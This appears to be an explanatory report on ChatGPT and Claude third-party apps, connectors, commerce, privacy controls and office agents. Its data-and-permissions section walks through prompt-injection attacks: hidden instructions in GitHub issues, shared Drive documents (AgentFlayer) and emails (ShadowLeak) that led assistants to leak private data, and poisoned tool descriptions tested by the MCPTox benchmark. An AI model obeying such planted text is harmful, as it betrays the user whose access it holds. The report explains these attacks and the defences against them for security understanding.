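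One developer's app had about 50 users a day, and 60% of them did something meaningful with it. The developer estimated that about five million people a week asked ChatGPT questions that closely matched the app's description. If that estimate is roughly right, the app reached about one in 14,000 of them. Other posts described no traffic at all, or a drop to one or two users a day.

The developers partly blamed the directory's category pages, which they said never changed and mainly showed big brands such as Canva. Their apps' directory pages also did not appear in Google's results, apparently because the text loaded only after the page opened. One developer had arranged for other websites to link to an app's page and considered that work wasted.

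A participant who seems to work for OpenAI replied that the directory listings were "fairly manual" and that the company was trying different ways to show connectors to users fairly. Developers asked for user ratings, a section for new apps and rankings based on actual use. The participant liked the ideas but could not say when OpenAI might adopt them. Developers whose apps are doing well have less reason to post in the thread, so the numbers reported there may be worse than average.

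The best way for a new app to reach users is for the assistant to suggest it, because users don't have to know the app exists. Several developers in the thread suspected that ChatGPT was not suggesting their apps at all. They may have been right, since Сизов still described suggestions as an upcoming feature after DevDay in September 2026. Claude has suggested connectors since April 2026.

### Rankings and paid placement

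When OpenAI opened submissions in December 2025, it said that apps that "resonate with users" might get a more prominent place in the directory or a recommendation from ChatGPT. Under its slightly more specific guidelines of August 2026, plugins with "strong real-world utility and high user satisfaction" may qualify for better placement or suggestions. OpenAI does not explain in the guidelines how it measures utility or satisfaction.

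The August change, which favours plugins that people keep using, gives developers a clearer target. Continued use is also harder to fake than a high number of installations. But the change could disadvantage good services that people need only a few times a year, such as hotel booking, compared with those they use every day, such as Slack. To avoid this, OpenAI would have to compare plugins with others of the same kind.

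Because the model chooses tools by their names and descriptions, developers could word these to promote their own plugins. OpenAI therefore bans tool names such as `best` and `pick_me`. It also bans descriptions that criticise a competitor, tell the model to prefer one plugin, or encourage the model to use a plugin for requests it was not made for.

Anthropic's policy is simpler. It promises to accept no paid placements and says Claude has no ads and never will. A small hotel site therefore can't be outbid for its place in Claude, but it also can't buy ads there to attract its first customers, as it could on Google.

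ChatGPT carries advertising, and The Decoder expected free users to see more of it after OpenAI scaled back its plans for sales commissions in March 2026. OpenAI doesn't allow plugins to show ads or exist mainly to advertise something. It is less clear whether buying ads in ChatGPT can improve a company's chances of being suggested. The plugin guidelines don't list payment among the ways to gain prominence, but they contain no promise like Anthropic's that rules it out.

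### What Bloomberg found

Bloomberg published its investigation of ChatGPT's apps on 30 March 2026 after speaking to large partners and to small companies that build or track apps, according to *OpenAI's "App Store" dream encounters cold reality*, GMT8 Press' translated account of the article. The interviewees included Glenn Fogel, chief executive of Booking Holdings, which owns Booking.com; two executives at Fractal, a startup whose tools help non-programmers build chat apps; and a co-founder of a service that tracks ChatGPT's apps.

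#### Hidden apps and little traffic

Fogel said ChatGPT still sent Booking.com little traffic, and that travellers could find listings more easily on Booking.com itself. His company continued to spend heavily on Google ads. StubHub, which sells event tickets, did not see its ChatGPT app as an important source of customers either, so at least two partners had not received the main benefit they were offered.

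#### Limited functions

Some partners had held back functions because they did not want to hand customer relationships and payments to OpenAI. They also had reason to doubt that people would pay in the chat. In a survey by Criteo, an advertising technology company, 55% of consumers said they were especially cautious about giving payment information to AI. This is what people say about AI in general, and some might still pay through an app from a company they trust.

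These first two problems probably reinforced each other. If few people find an app, its maker has little reason to add functions, and people have little reason to look for an app with few functions.

#### Slow approval

Fractal's chief executive said the approval process was long and difficult for some developers. OpenAI used AI to help review submissions, but the AI sometimes flagged problems that did not exist, so a person had to step in.

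#### Faulty tools

Apps could suddenly stop working properly while developers were testing them. Fractal's chief technology officer said his team then had to work out what OpenAI had changed. OpenAI kept a log of changes to its app framework, but did not promptly list the bugs that developers reported on its forum.

#### Missing usage data

The co-founder of the tracking service said OpenAI treated users' prompts as private, which left companies with little information about how their apps were doing. Some did not know whether a live app was working reliably or reaching the right people. They also had no proven way to make an app more visible, whereas iPhone developers can test ways to improve their ranking.

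Companies can count the tool calls their apps receive, because every call goes to their own server. The forum developer with 50 users a day evidently had such figures. But the server gets no call when ChatGPT considers an app and chooses something else. Booking.com could therefore see how many people searched for hotels in Lisbon through its app, but not how many asked ChatGPT about Lisbon hotels and never saw the app.

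#### How far the findings go

Bloomberg named few sources, and they had their own interests. Booking.com would rather have travellers come to it directly, and the two smaller companies sell services to people who make apps. Still, their complaints about visibility match those on OpenAI's forum.

OpenAI had faced a similar complaint about its GPT Store. Four months after Altman announced the store, some developers were disappointed by the lack of customers, according to Palazzolo in *OpenAI’s Chatbot App Store Is Off to a Slow Start*. Apps could show a service's own interface, which custom GPTs were not designed to do, but app makers still needed users to find them.

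Bloomberg's findings are about ChatGPT, so they don't show whether Claude's partners fared better. Anthropic's consumer partners face much the same choice over payments and customer contact. Many of its workplace partners have less at stake, because someone who connects Asana to Claude usually already pays for Asana or works for a company that does.

### OpenAI's reply and later changes

OpenAI accepted part of the criticism. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company was still early in its work on apps and that "there are areas where the developer experience needs to improve". According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Aims to Improve Developer Experience Around Third-Party ChatGPT Apps*, the spokesperson also promised to make apps easier to build, with greater reliability and fewer surprises for developers.

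Approvals had already become faster, according to both OpenAI and the tracking service. The tracker counted nearly 70 approved apps in the week before the article. It had previously counted three to five a day, or at most 35 a week, so the rate had at least roughly doubled. OpenAI declined to give Bloomberg its own figures.

Most of the later changes were meant to help people find apps. OpenAI merged its two catalogues in July, changed the rankings in August and gave some plugins a place in the sidebar in September. ifeng's *OpenAI年度发布会实录* (2026), a Chinese account of DevDay, reports that OpenAI also revised how people discover plugins and how developers submit them. These changes address the complaints about hidden apps and slow approval more directly than the complaint about missing data.

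OpenAI's always-on Dots could also increase app use. At DevDay, OpenAI said Dots could work with more than 4,000 apps, including any that the user had already connected. When the user is away, a Dot can look for ways to help, but only with tools that read information. It might compare Lisbon hotels on Booking.com overnight and have three options ready in the morning. Booking.com would get more searches, but the traveller might not notice where the results came from.

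#### How many people use apps?

The published figures are not enough to answer this question. Besides the total of 1.2 billion weekly users, *蘋果、Google小心了！OpenAI新功能發動奇襲，直指App Store商業模式* (張, 2026) reports from DevDay that ChatGPT Work and Codex together had more than 35 million weekly users and that 2.5 million businesses used OpenAI's products.

None of these is a count of people who use apps or plugins. Anthropic's April announcement also does not give the number of people who use connectors.

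An app maker needs to know how many people see its app, how many of them use it and how many then become customers. The figure of 50 daily users from the forum thread is closer to this than anything in the two companies' announcements, but it comes from one developer and covers only one app.

### Selling through an app

When OpenAI launched apps in October 2025, it promised to explain later that year how developers could make money from them. In December, it said apps could link to the developer's own website or phone app, where customers could pay for physical goods. It was also considering allowing sales of digital goods.

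By August 2026, this was still the normal arrangement. OpenAI tells developers to use a checkout on their own website and does not let them put another company's checkout inside a plugin. The guidelines allow plugins to conduct commerce "only for physical goods" and ban the sale of digital products and services. A hotel stay fits neither category, but OpenAI has promoted Booking.com's app since launch, so it evidently allows travel bookings.

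The ban on digital sales is a bigger problem for companies that depend on subscriptions, such as Coursera or Spotify. Existing subscribers can sign in and use what they have paid for. If someone without a subscription asks for a paid feature, the plugin can explain why it is unavailable and link to a page describing the plans, but not to a page where the person can subscribe. An app in ChatGPT therefore mostly serves these companies' existing customers, even though most of the people OpenAI lets them reach are not yet customers.

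#### Apple's terms for mini apps

If OpenAI allows digital sales, Apple may want a share of those made on iPhones. In November 2025, Apple introduced terms for mini apps, small apps that run inside a larger one. According to GMT8 Press, Apple takes a 15% commission on purchases made in them.

GMT8 Press presents the terms as an attempt to slow the rise of "super apps" like ChatGPT. They can also be seen as a discount, because Apple's standard commission on digital purchases is 30%. The terms matter little to OpenAI's partners for now, because plugins can't sell digital products and Apple doesn't take its commission on physical goods or hotel stays.

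### Why OpenAI scaled back Instant Checkout

OpenAI had also tried to bring payment into ChatGPT. On 29 September 2025, a week before it launched apps, it announced Instant Checkout for users in the United States (Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI rolls out ‘instant’ purchases directly from ChatGPT, in a radical shift*). The feature started with sellers on Etsy, the marketplace for handmade and vintage goods, and was supposed to expand to more than a million merchants that use Shopify's online store software.

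Instant Checkout runs on the Agentic Commerce Protocol, an open standard that OpenAI developed with the payment company Stripe. According to Tech Times, when someone buys a product in ChatGPT, Stripe issues a token that stands in for the buyer's payment details. ChatGPT passes the token to the merchant, who uses it to complete the charge. The merchant pays a small fee. OpenAI said the service did not raise prices or influence which products ChatGPT showed.

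On 3 March 2026, Shopify's president told investors that only about a dozen of the company's merchants were selling through AI tools, including Google's and Microsoft's assistants, according to Retail Systems' *OpenAI to pivot from ‘Instant Checkout’ ChatGPT feature months after launch*. Retail Systems also cited a report in The Information that people were researching products in ChatGPT but not buying them there.

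The retreat took about a week:

- On 4 March, OpenAI removed Instant Checkout for Shopify merchants and other retailers, according to Forrester. On the same day, a Walmart executive called it "a very temporary moment in time", as Retail Insight Network reported.
- On 6 March, Shopify confirmed that its merchants' products would still appear in ChatGPT, according to Forrester's *What It Means That The Leader In “Agentic Commerce” Just Pulled Back*.
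- On 11 March, OpenAI said it would concentrate on retailers' own apps in ChatGPT.

Shopify merchants' customers now pay in the merchant's own online store, which opens in a browser inside ChatGPT's phone app or in a new tab on the web.

OpenAI has not completely abandoned checkout inside ChatGPT, although Forrester described it as gone. The August guidelines list Instant Checkout as a beta for selected marketplaces, and OpenAI says it may extend the service to others. OpenAI also kept the Agentic Commerce Protocol, which it has used since 24 March to bring more product information into ChatGPT. This helps people choose a product even if they pay elsewhere.

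OpenAI's official reasons were that purchases would be smoother in apps and that merchants would have more control over them. The reported lack of buyers and sellers is probably the more important reason, but the two are related, since merchants who wanted to keep control had little reason to join.

The Decoder pointed out that the decision would send some or all of OpenAI's expected sales commissions to app partners, and that only about 5% of ChatGPT's users pay for it. Retailers got a better deal because they keep their own checkout and their customers' details, although some shoppers will give up when they have to leave the chat.

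### Taking a ChatGPT subscription elsewhere

In September 2026, OpenAI introduced "Sign in with ChatGPT", which lets Plus and Pro subscribers use their plan's AI allowance inside 16 partner products. Apps work in the opposite direction, bringing a partner's product into ChatGPT. According to 張, the 16 products include Notion, Vercel (a web hosting company) and Devin (Cognition's coding agent).

A company that adds AI to its product normally pays for the model each time a customer uses it, and usually passes the cost on. If customers bring their own AI allowance, the company can avoid some of that cost, and customers don't have to pay for AI twice. The company earns nothing directly from this, but it could make the product cheaper to try.

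It also avoids much of the trade-off that Booking.com faces, because people stay in the partner's product, with its own design and checkout, while OpenAI supplies the sign-in and the model. Altman reportedly said that companies in 2023 wanted ChatGPT inside their apps, and this arrangement is close to that. But the partner becomes more dependent on OpenAI, because customers who sign in this way may expect their allowance to keep working there.

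### Marketplaces for large customers

OpenAI also launched the OpenAI Marketplace at DevDay, for companies that sell software to large organisations. Large customers often commit in advance to spending a certain amount with a supplier. Shipper explains that eligible customers can now spend part of their commitment to OpenAI on approved software from partners. ifeng counted 32 partners at launch, including Adobe, Figma, HubSpot, Salesforce and the security company CrowdStrike.

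For example, a bank that has committed more money to OpenAI than it is likely to use could spend some of the remainder on HubSpot. This makes HubSpot's sale easier because the bank has already set the money aside. DevRev (2026), which sells software for customer and employee support, used this as the main selling point when it announced it was joining.

A Marketplace sale doesn't depend on anyone finding a plugin or on ChatGPT suggesting one, so it avoids the problem that Bloomberg's sources complained about most. But the Marketplace doesn't help Booking.com, whose customers are mostly individual travellers, or a small developer that isn't on OpenAI's list. Anthropic also has a marketplace, where enterprise customers can put existing spending commitments toward partners' software.

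OpenAI announced no billing or revenue-sharing system at DevDay comparable to those of traditional app stores, according to 張, citing TechCrunch. A developer with a popular free plugin therefore still had no standard way to earn money from it.

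## What can go wrong with data and permissions?

The most serious risk is that an assistant follows instructions in somebody else's email or document and misuses the access its user gave it. In 2025, security researchers made this happen in both ChatGPT and Claude. Both companies offer detailed controls, but OpenAI's *Admin controls, security, and compliance for plugins and apps* warns workplaces that its safeguards "do not eliminate" the risk. A smaller risk is that each request can send part of the conversation to another company, even when everything works as intended.

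### Where the data goes

Suppose a purchasing manager has connected Google Drive and Gmail. She asks the assistant to find a supplier's latest offer and draft a reply.

The model first sends Google Drive a tool call, which may contain very little data. In a sample record of such a call in OpenAI's *App Security Whitepaper* (2026), the request is a single search phrase, "List recent architecture decisions", and the response is two document titles with links.

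Other requests contain more. According to OpenAI's *Data sharing and privacy for apps in ChatGPT*, an app may receive relevant parts of the conversation and, if the user has Memory on, relevant things ChatGPT remembers about them. It may also receive the user's IP address, device type, language and approximate location. If someone asks Canva for a flyer for "my business", Canva may learn from ChatGPT's memory that the business is dog walking. The app gets only what is in that request and cannot browse the user's memories.

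Anthropic promises that connected apps don't have access to a user's other conversations. It also bans software in its directory from extracting Claude's memory, chat history or uploaded files, and from collecting unnecessary conversation data, even for logs. It is less clear what information a partner's full application receives when it opens beside the chat. Cornelißen looked through Anthropic's pages in November 2026 and found no statement on how much of the conversation an embedded app receives, or on how long anyone stores the data it displays.

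#### What the assistant keeps

The supplier's offer comes back as text in the model's context. OpenAI says ChatGPT processes only the passages it retrieves from the file and keeps them for as long as the workspace keeps its chats. Anthropic logs the inputs and results of tool calls.

ChatGPT may save details from an app in its memory, unless the app or source prevents this. It may also use those details in a web search, so a phrase from a confidential offer could end up in the query. Some connected sources restrict web access for this or similar reasons.

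Disconnecting Google Drive stops future access but does not delete what ChatGPT already has. The manager would have to delete the chats, saved files and memories separately. When a user disconnects a service from Claude, Anthropic deletes its login token for that service. In both cases, the outside service's own privacy policy covers the information it received.

#### Training

Neither company trains its models on data from workplace accounts by default. For personal accounts, OpenAI may train on information from apps if the user has left "Improve the model for everyone" on, although some apps and sources are excluded.

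Anthropic's position on personal accounts is less clear. In April 2026, Anthropic told users without qualification that it doesn't train on data from connected apps. Its documentation from the same month says only that training on consumer data requires an explicit opt-in, and doesn't specify whether that opt-in covers data returned by connectors.

### How a document can mislead the model

Whoever wrote the supplier's offer could have included an instruction to the model, perhaps in lettering too small for the manager to notice. The model receives her request and the document as text in the same context, and it may follow the instruction as if it came from her. This is called *prompt injection*. The attacker doesn't need her password, because the model already has access to her files.

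The sandbox around an app's interface does not prevent this attack, because it only restricts what the service's page can do in the browser. The offer reaches the model as a tool result, without passing through that page, so the attack can work even through a service that has no interface.

An interface can add another route, because it can send the model notes about what the user has clicked. These notes, which OpenAI calls "whispers", don't appear in the conversation. OpenAI treats them as untrusted input and says they cannot carry out actions themselves. It also warns that a misleading interface could encourage people to do something unsafe.

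Both companies store login tokens outside the model's context. This makes it harder to trick the model into revealing a token, but it doesn't stop the model from misusing the connection.

#### Why more connections raise the stakes

A misleading document might cause a wrong summary if the manager has connected only Google Drive. If she has also connected Gmail, the document might cause the assistant to email her other suppliers' prices to a stranger. In June 2025, Simon Willison used the term "lethal trifecta" for the combination of private data, untrusted text and a way to send information out. Google Drive can supply the first two, and Gmail can supply all three.

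People can easily build up this combination without thinking about it, because they connect services one at a time. In Claude, a connected service is available in every conversation unless the user switches it off. Anthropic's *Manage Claude's tool access* describes an "On demand" mode in which Claude loads connectors only when it finds them relevant. This saves space in the conversation, but Claude can still reach every connected service.

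Automatic tasks add another risk. A ChatGPT task can start when a Gmail message arrives, so anyone who can email the user may be able to get text to the model while the user is away. The task still pauses if an action needs approval.

### What researchers have demonstrated

Three demonstrations from 2025 show how this works with real products.

In May 2025, Invariant Labs, a Swiss AI security company, connected Claude's desktop app to GitHub, where programmers store code, and asked Claude to look at the problems reported in a public project. Anyone could file a report, and one contained instructions for the model. Claude then copied information from the user's private projects into the public one. The researchers said GitHub could not solve the problem by changing its server alone, because the server had worked as designed. They recommended letting an agent use only one project per session.

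**ChatGPT and Google Drive, August 2025.** At the Black Hat security conference, researchers from the company Zenity presented an attack called AgentFlayer. They shared a document with a test user and hid instructions in it. When the user asked ChatGPT for a summary, it searched the user's Drive for access keys and sent them to the researchers. Zenity had already reported the attack to OpenAI, which introduced measures against it. In its 2026 whitepaper, OpenAI says only that monitoring and other tools "can" mitigate prompts like those in AgentFlayer.

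**ChatGPT and Gmail, September 2025.** The security company Radware published an attack called ShadowLeak on ChatGPT's deep research feature. A single email with hidden instructions could make ChatGPT send out personal data from the user's Gmail inbox while working on an ordinary research request. Radware reported that the final version of the attack succeeded every time. The data left from OpenAI's servers, so security software on the victim's own network could not detect this. Radware reported the problem in June, and OpenAI had fixed it by early August.

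These were researchers' tests, not thefts from customers, and they don't show how often such attacks happen. The two fixes in ChatGPT blocked specific attack routes but did not give the model a reliable way to tell a user's instructions from a stranger's.

MCPTox, a benchmark by Zhiqiang Wang and colleagues (2025), measured a related weakness on a larger scale. The researchers hid harmful instructions in tool descriptions, which the model reads before it chooses a tool. They built 1,312 test cases around 45 real MCP servers and tried them on 20 models. OpenAI's o1-mini carried out the attack in 72.8% of cases. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused more often than any other model, but in fewer than 3% of cases. More capable models were often easier to mislead because they were better at following instructions. Both companies have replaced these models several times since, so the percentages don't apply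 to the assistants of December 2026.

OpenAI says it now trains its models on large numbers of artificial attacks and teaches them to give trusted instructions priority over text in documents. ChatGPT also blocks links to some untrusted destinations. OpenAI says the training has "measurably increased resistance" to prompt injection, but gives no measurements with that claim.

### How much app review helps

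App review can keep out dishonest or careless developers, but it would not have prevented any of the three demonstrations, because GitHub, Google Drive and Gmail are legitimate services and the harmful text came from other people.

Anthropic scans each submitted connector automatically and by default lists it as a Community connector. It may then select a connector that it considers highly useful for Verified review, in which reviewers test every tool. Most of the protection for Community listings therefore comes from the scan and from rules that apply to every listing:

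- Functions that read data must be separate from functions that change it, so that users and administrators can allow one without the other.
- A tool's description must match what it does. It may not contain hidden instructions or interfere with Claude's use of other tools.
- Each tool must carry a label that identifies it as read-only or as able to change or delete data.

Claude can use the label to decide whether to ask the user before running a tool. The developer writes the label, so a wrong one could let a harmful action run without Claude asking first. A functional test might catch the error, but an automatic scan may not, because the tool's code runs on the developer's server.

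Anthropic's rules also ban tool descriptions that direct Claude to fetch behavioral instructions from an outside source. Since November, however, Anthropic has allowed servers to supply such instructions as skills, so a user who connects a service now also has to trust any skills it adds later.

OpenAI reviews the plugins in its public directory too, but neither company vouches for custom connections that users or workplaces add. OpenAI runs some automatic checks on these, such as blocking known malicious addresses, and advises organisations to treat anything they send to a custom server as shared outside the organisation.

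### When the assistants ask first

Users first decide what to share on the service's login page, where they may have to accept every permission or none. In May 2026, a customer of Klaviyo, an email marketing service, wanted to connect Claude but could not untick any of the requested permissions. The solution suggested in the forum thread *How to restrict Claude's data access when using the Klaviyo MCP connector* was to add Klaviyo as a custom connector, with a read-only setting in the server's address. This would give Claude less access, but Anthropic does not verify custom connectors.

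Anthropic says Claude may also request broader permissions than necessary. This can happen when a connector doesn't specify which permissions it requires, so Claude requests those published by the service's login system instead.

#### ChatGPT's permission settings

In June 2026, OpenAI began letting users choose when apps need permission: always, before any change, or only before important changes. By late November there were four levels, which OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* describes:

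- *Always ask* covers both reading and making changes.
- *Allow read actions* lets ChatGPT read freely but requires approval for changes.
- *Allow low-risk actions* also lets ChatGPT make changes that it considers low-risk. It may ask about riskier ones or refuse them.
- *Allow all actions* removes the remaining approval requests. OpenAI labels it as an elevated risk and offers it only for some individual apps or accounts.

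The third level appears to be the default, because OpenAI says it applies when no other setting overrides it. Actions that may need extra review include sending a message, editing or deleting a file, changing who has access to something, making a purchase and sharing sensitive personal information. ChatGPT might therefore draft the manager's reply without asking her, but sending it could require her approval.

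OpenAI wrote in its June whitepaper that ChatGPT "requires user confirmation" before it changes anything in an outside service, but it also wrote that administrators can have ChatGPT ask only before important or sensitive actions. Whether ChatGPT asks therefore depends on the settings, so a company should check its own instead of relying on the general promise.

#### Claude's approvals

Claude's users can also allow an action permanently or have Claude ask each time. These choices apply in partners' full applications too, so if someone permanently allowed Claude to edit an Asana project before November, Claude won't ask again before editing it in the open application. Cornelißen advises companies to review such approvals and to be as strict with Claude's editing rights as with those of a new colleague on probation.

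#### Purchases and money

Anthropic says Claude is "designed to check with you first" before it books or buys something. This describes intended behavior, which is a weaker safeguard than a technical barrier. Anthropic has a firmer rule for the riskiest cases: it does not normally accept connectors into its directory if they transfer money or carry out financial transactions.

OpenAI allows some of these. For example, adults with a US ChatGPT account can use certain plugins to trade assets. The customer must confirm each trade separately through a process the financial provider controls, and a permission saved in ChatGPT does not count. A misled model could still propose a bad trade, but the provider would need the customer's confirmation before carrying it out.

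### What administrators can limit

Employers can set limits that individual employees cannot remove. The main controls in late 2026 were:

| | ChatGPT | Claude |
|---|---|---|
| What is on at first | Business: apps are on. New Enterprise and Edu workspaces: a selected set is on, and new apps are generally off | Team and Enterprise: connectors are off until an owner adds them |
| Limits on actions | Reading and writing functions can be switched on or off in apps that support this | Each function can be set to "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked" |
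| Functions added later | Allow all, allow only those that read, or allow none | Existing approvals for all of a connector's tools cover the November 2026 features |
| Work accounts in personal assistants | Enterprise customers can ask OpenAI to block new connections to supported apps | Enterprise owners can block connections for services on their verified domains |
| Confidential Microsoft content | Administrators can exclude content with certain labels in SharePoint, Teams and Outlook | Administrators can block content with certain labels, on a best-effort basis |

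When an organisation enables a connector in Claude, the connector's interactive views are turned on too, including the full applications introduced in November. According to Anthropic, owners can disable the tools that display the views and keep the connector's text functions. File transfers through connectors, however, stay off on Team and Enterprise plans until an owner enables them.

The controls that block content by sensitivity label have gaps. OpenAI can exclude a labelled Outlook message but does not check the attachments' own labels. Anthropic's *Block files and email by sensitivity label, now generally available* describes the blocking as only best effort. If an assistant must never read a file, the company should also restrict access to it in Microsoft's own system.

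OpenAI's most useful control against prompt injection may be Parameter Constraints, which limits what the model can put in a tool call. For example, an Enterprise administrator can allow ChatGPT to send email only to company addresses. If a supplier's document then misled the model into emailing price lists to a stranger, the rule would block the message. It would also block the manager's reply to the supplier until the administrator added the supplier's address.

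### The problem with asking too often

An approval request protects people only if they read it, and they are less likely to read requests that appear often. Frequent requests are common enough that Audiense, which sells audience research software, answers a customer question about them. Its *Why am I constantly asked to grant permission?* explains that Claude asks for approval by default.

There is some evidence that people stop paying attention to permission requests, but it comes mostly from programming. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that users of Claude Code approved 93% of its permission requests, and described "approval fatigue" as a problem. Most of those requests were probably harmless, so the figure doesn't prove carelessness, but it does mean that users get used to clicking yes, and a rare dangerous request looks much like the others. In 2025, Invariant Labs noted that many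 users of Claude's desktop app allowed tools permanently and stopped checking individual actions. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have published approval rates for connectors or apps.

Both companies have responded by letting software make more of these decisions. ChatGPT's low-risk setting does this for apps. The desktop program has a similar mode, Auto-review, for requests to use files or the internet, and OpenAI warns that it "can make mistakes". People who are asked fewer questions might read each one more carefully, but they might not notice when the software makes a wrong decision.

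A sensible compromise for the purchasing manager would be to let the assistant search Google Drive without asking but require her approval for every email it sends. She would then see perhaps a few requests a day and could check each message before it left the company.

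## Is the assistant replacing the switch between applications?

The assistant is replacing the switch for some tasks. People can ask ChatGPT or Claude to check a calendar, search their team's messages and draft a reply without opening other applications. Two reviewers who tried OpenAI's newest agents quickly got used to working this way, although the agents were unreliable and the work sometimes still moved between different parts of ChatGPT. Software makers have also added assistants to their own programs, so some people can avoid switching without moving their work into ChatGPT or Claude.

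### What the claim means

The claim is that people can now do in one conversation what used to require switching between several applications, though they may still need just as many applications. When Claude looks up a customer in Salesforce, the employee no longer has to open Salesforce, but Salesforce still stores the record and the employer still pays for the software.

Axios' *How tech can make work harder* (2022) gives a good test case. To meet one client, a salesperson switches among email, a calendar, workplace chat such as Slack, a customer database such as Salesforce, and programs for video calls, note-taking and presentations, and perhaps a system for booking the room. Tori Paulman, an analyst at the research company Gartner, told Axios that a business process takes six to eight applications on average.

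Each program the salesperson can leave closed is evidence that the assistant is replacing the switch between applications. If she opens Salesforce to check that the assistant changed the right field, she has still switched.

### What switching costs

The most detailed figures come from a 2022 Harvard Business Review study by Rohan Narayana Murty, Sandeep Dadlani and Rajath B. Das. They studied 137 users at three Fortune 500 companies, according to No Jitter, a trade site. These users switched between applications and websites nearly 1,200 times a day and lost 9% of their working year to it, Axios reported.

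In an eight-hour day, 9% is about 43 minutes. These users switched every 24 seconds on average, so each switch took a little over two seconds. Smaller employers have the problem too. DiSabatino (2022), who reported the study for the insurance trade, wrote that small firms often have tens of applications and sometimes hundreds.

An assistant could save only part of those 43 minutes. If it eliminated one switch in ten, the salesperson would save about four minutes a day, and checking one piece of the assistant's work could easily take that long. The figures also come from a small sample at very large companies, so they may not apply to her.

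However, the seconds lost after each switch are only part of the burden. *ChatGPT's new Space wants to replace the copy-paste dance with Google Docs* (Keverenge, 2026) describes a typical user who brainstorms in ChatGPT, pastes the result into a document, collects colleagues' comments there and then returns to ChatGPT for another round. Assistants therefore created some of the switches that their developers now promise to remove. The 2022 study could not have included this routine because OpenAI had not yet released ChatGPT.

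### Four ways to avoid a switch

Anthropic and OpenAI both use four methods, which change the salesperson's work in different ways:

- *Show part of a service in the chat.* She asks for a message to her colleagues, and Slack's preview appears in the conversation. She can stay there as long as the preview has the functions she needs.
- *Open the whole application inside the assistant.* She edits the client's file in its usual editor, beside the chat. She doesn't change windows, but she still has to move her attention between the chat and the file. A program that logged only which window was in front would miss that effort.
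- *Send an agent to do the work.* The agent reads her emails, Slack messages and Salesforce records while she does something else. This can remove the most switches, but it also gives her the least chance to notice a mistake.
- *Replace the application.* She makes her slides with the assistant's own presentation tool and leaves PowerPoint closed.

| Method | Claude | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Show part of a service | Interactive connectors, January 2026 | Apps, October 2025 |
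| Open the whole application | Partners' full editors, November 2026 | Plugin extensions, September 2026, where a partner has built a full-screen view |
| Send an agent | Cowork, January 2026; Duet, October 2026 | Workspace agents, April 2026; ChatGPT Work, July 2026; Dots, September 2026 |
| Replace the application | Docs and Slides, September 2026; Sheets and Whiteboards, November 2026 | Space and Pages, September 2026; Slides, October 2026 |

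#### Claude's agents

Anthropic released Cowork on 12 January 2026, two weeks before the interactive connectors. Cowork uses Claude Code's abilities for office work that needs no programming. The Decoder's *Anthropic opens Claude Cowork AI agent to all Pro subscribers* lists two examples, sorting files and gathering information from several documents. The first version ran only on Macs and could use the files stored on them.

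Over the following months, Cowork needed less of the user's attention. Anthropic added scheduled tasks in February. In March, it began testing a feature that lets Claude point and click on the user's screen. In July, Anthropic brought Cowork to phones and the web, and tasks could continue after the user closed her laptop.

Claude can also work in the browser. According to Anthropic's *The Claude in Chrome side panel is now Claude Cowork*, it can click links, type and fill in forms across several tabs, using accounts the user is already signed in to. If the salesperson's room-booking system has a website but no connector, Claude may still be able to book the room.

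Until September, users had to switch between ordinary chat and Cowork depending on the request. Anthropic removed this switch in two steps. On 25 August, it merged the two memories. The Next Web's *Anthropic merges Claude chat and Cowork memory, on by default* explains that if a user mentions in one conversation that a deadline has moved, Claude knows this in the next. The second step was to merge the products themselves, an idea that Anthropic's *Claude Cowork and chat are now one Claude* sums up as "Hand over the task and Claude does the work." This merger began on 16 September with Pro and Max subscribers.

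Claude Duet, announced on 21 October, starts some of the work itself. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Duet* (2026) describes a short morning summary of the most important items across the user's connected apps. For the rest of the day, Duet monitors those apps and sends a message only when something needs attention. This could spare the salesperson from opening her inbox many times a day just to check for news.

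Duet is still a research preview with a waiting list, open to Pro and Max subscribers in the United States. On phones it is a separate app, so for now its users have one more app to open.

#### ChatGPT's agents

OpenAI began with agents for teams. Since April 2026, companies have been able to build workspace agents that colleagues can share. These agents carry out a repeated task across connected apps, on a schedule if needed.

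ChatGPT Work followed in July for individual users. *OpenAI x ChatGPT Work launch*, a firesidealpha newsletter, describes the demonstrations. In one, ChatGPT collected employee feedback from Slack, found the right people and scheduled meetings with them. It then analysed a company's finances and updated an Excel model and a PowerPoint presentation. In another, it turned a folder of documents and three browser tabs into slides in about 90 seconds. OpenAI chose these tasks, so they show what ChatGPT Work can do under favourable conditions.

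A Dot keeps running after it finishes a task. It has its own cloud computer and browser, and keeps track of the user's projects. *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (Keverenge, 2026) reported that Dots were first available to Pro, Business Premium and Enterprise users in some markets. On 2 December, OpenAI extended them to Plus subscribers worldwide and to Europe, and turned them on by default for Enterprise customers. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives the example of a Dot that notices a lower price for a television the user has just bought, checks the shop's price-match policy, and requests a refund once the user approves. Without the Dot, the user would need at least the shop's website and an inbox, and would probably never have noticed the new price.

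#### The assistants' own office tools

Anthropic began in June by opening Claude's draft reports beside the chat, where users can mark a passage and type the change they want. It released Claude Docs and Claude Slides in September.

On 10 November, Anthropic added three products for teams. Anthropic's *Claude Whiteboards, Claude Sheets, and Claude Data* (2026) says they are available on all paid plans. Vonk (2026), in *Claude gets Sheets, Whiteboards and Data*, explains what they do:

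- *Claude Whiteboards* turns a spoken or typed plan into a board with a timeline, dates and the people responsible, which colleagues can edit. It is in beta.
- *Claude Sheets* makes spreadsheets with several tabs, formulas and drop-down lists, and highlights each cell that Claude changes. It is also in beta.
- *Claude Data*, previously called Claude Dashboards, builds dashboards and short narrated videos from sources such as Salesforce and the database service Snowflake.

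Simons (2026), in *Claude now has its own workplace tools*, saw these as an attempt to take on Microsoft Office and Google Workspace.

OpenAI's equivalent is Space, a shared place in ChatGPT for files and for Pages, its own document type. A user can turn a conversation into a page, edit it and invite colleagues, each of whom works with their own ChatGPT. Users can also leave a comment asking ChatGPT or a Dot to make a change. At launch, phone users could read and share pages but not create or edit them.

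Altman said users could tell a page to check a team's channel and update itself, according to InternetUA's Ukrainian report *OpenAI запускає власний офісний пакет ChatGPT* (2026). The salesperson could then read her client page without looking through Slack first. Automatic updates were not ready in September, but some pages could update themselves by 24 November, Barlow reported in TechRadar's *I tried ChatGPT Space, OpenAI’s answer to Google Docs* (2026). By then, Plus subscribers also had Space.

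These tools help most when a whole team uses them. If a client wants a PowerPoint file, a salesperson can export one, but she will probably open it in PowerPoint before sending it.

### What reviewers found

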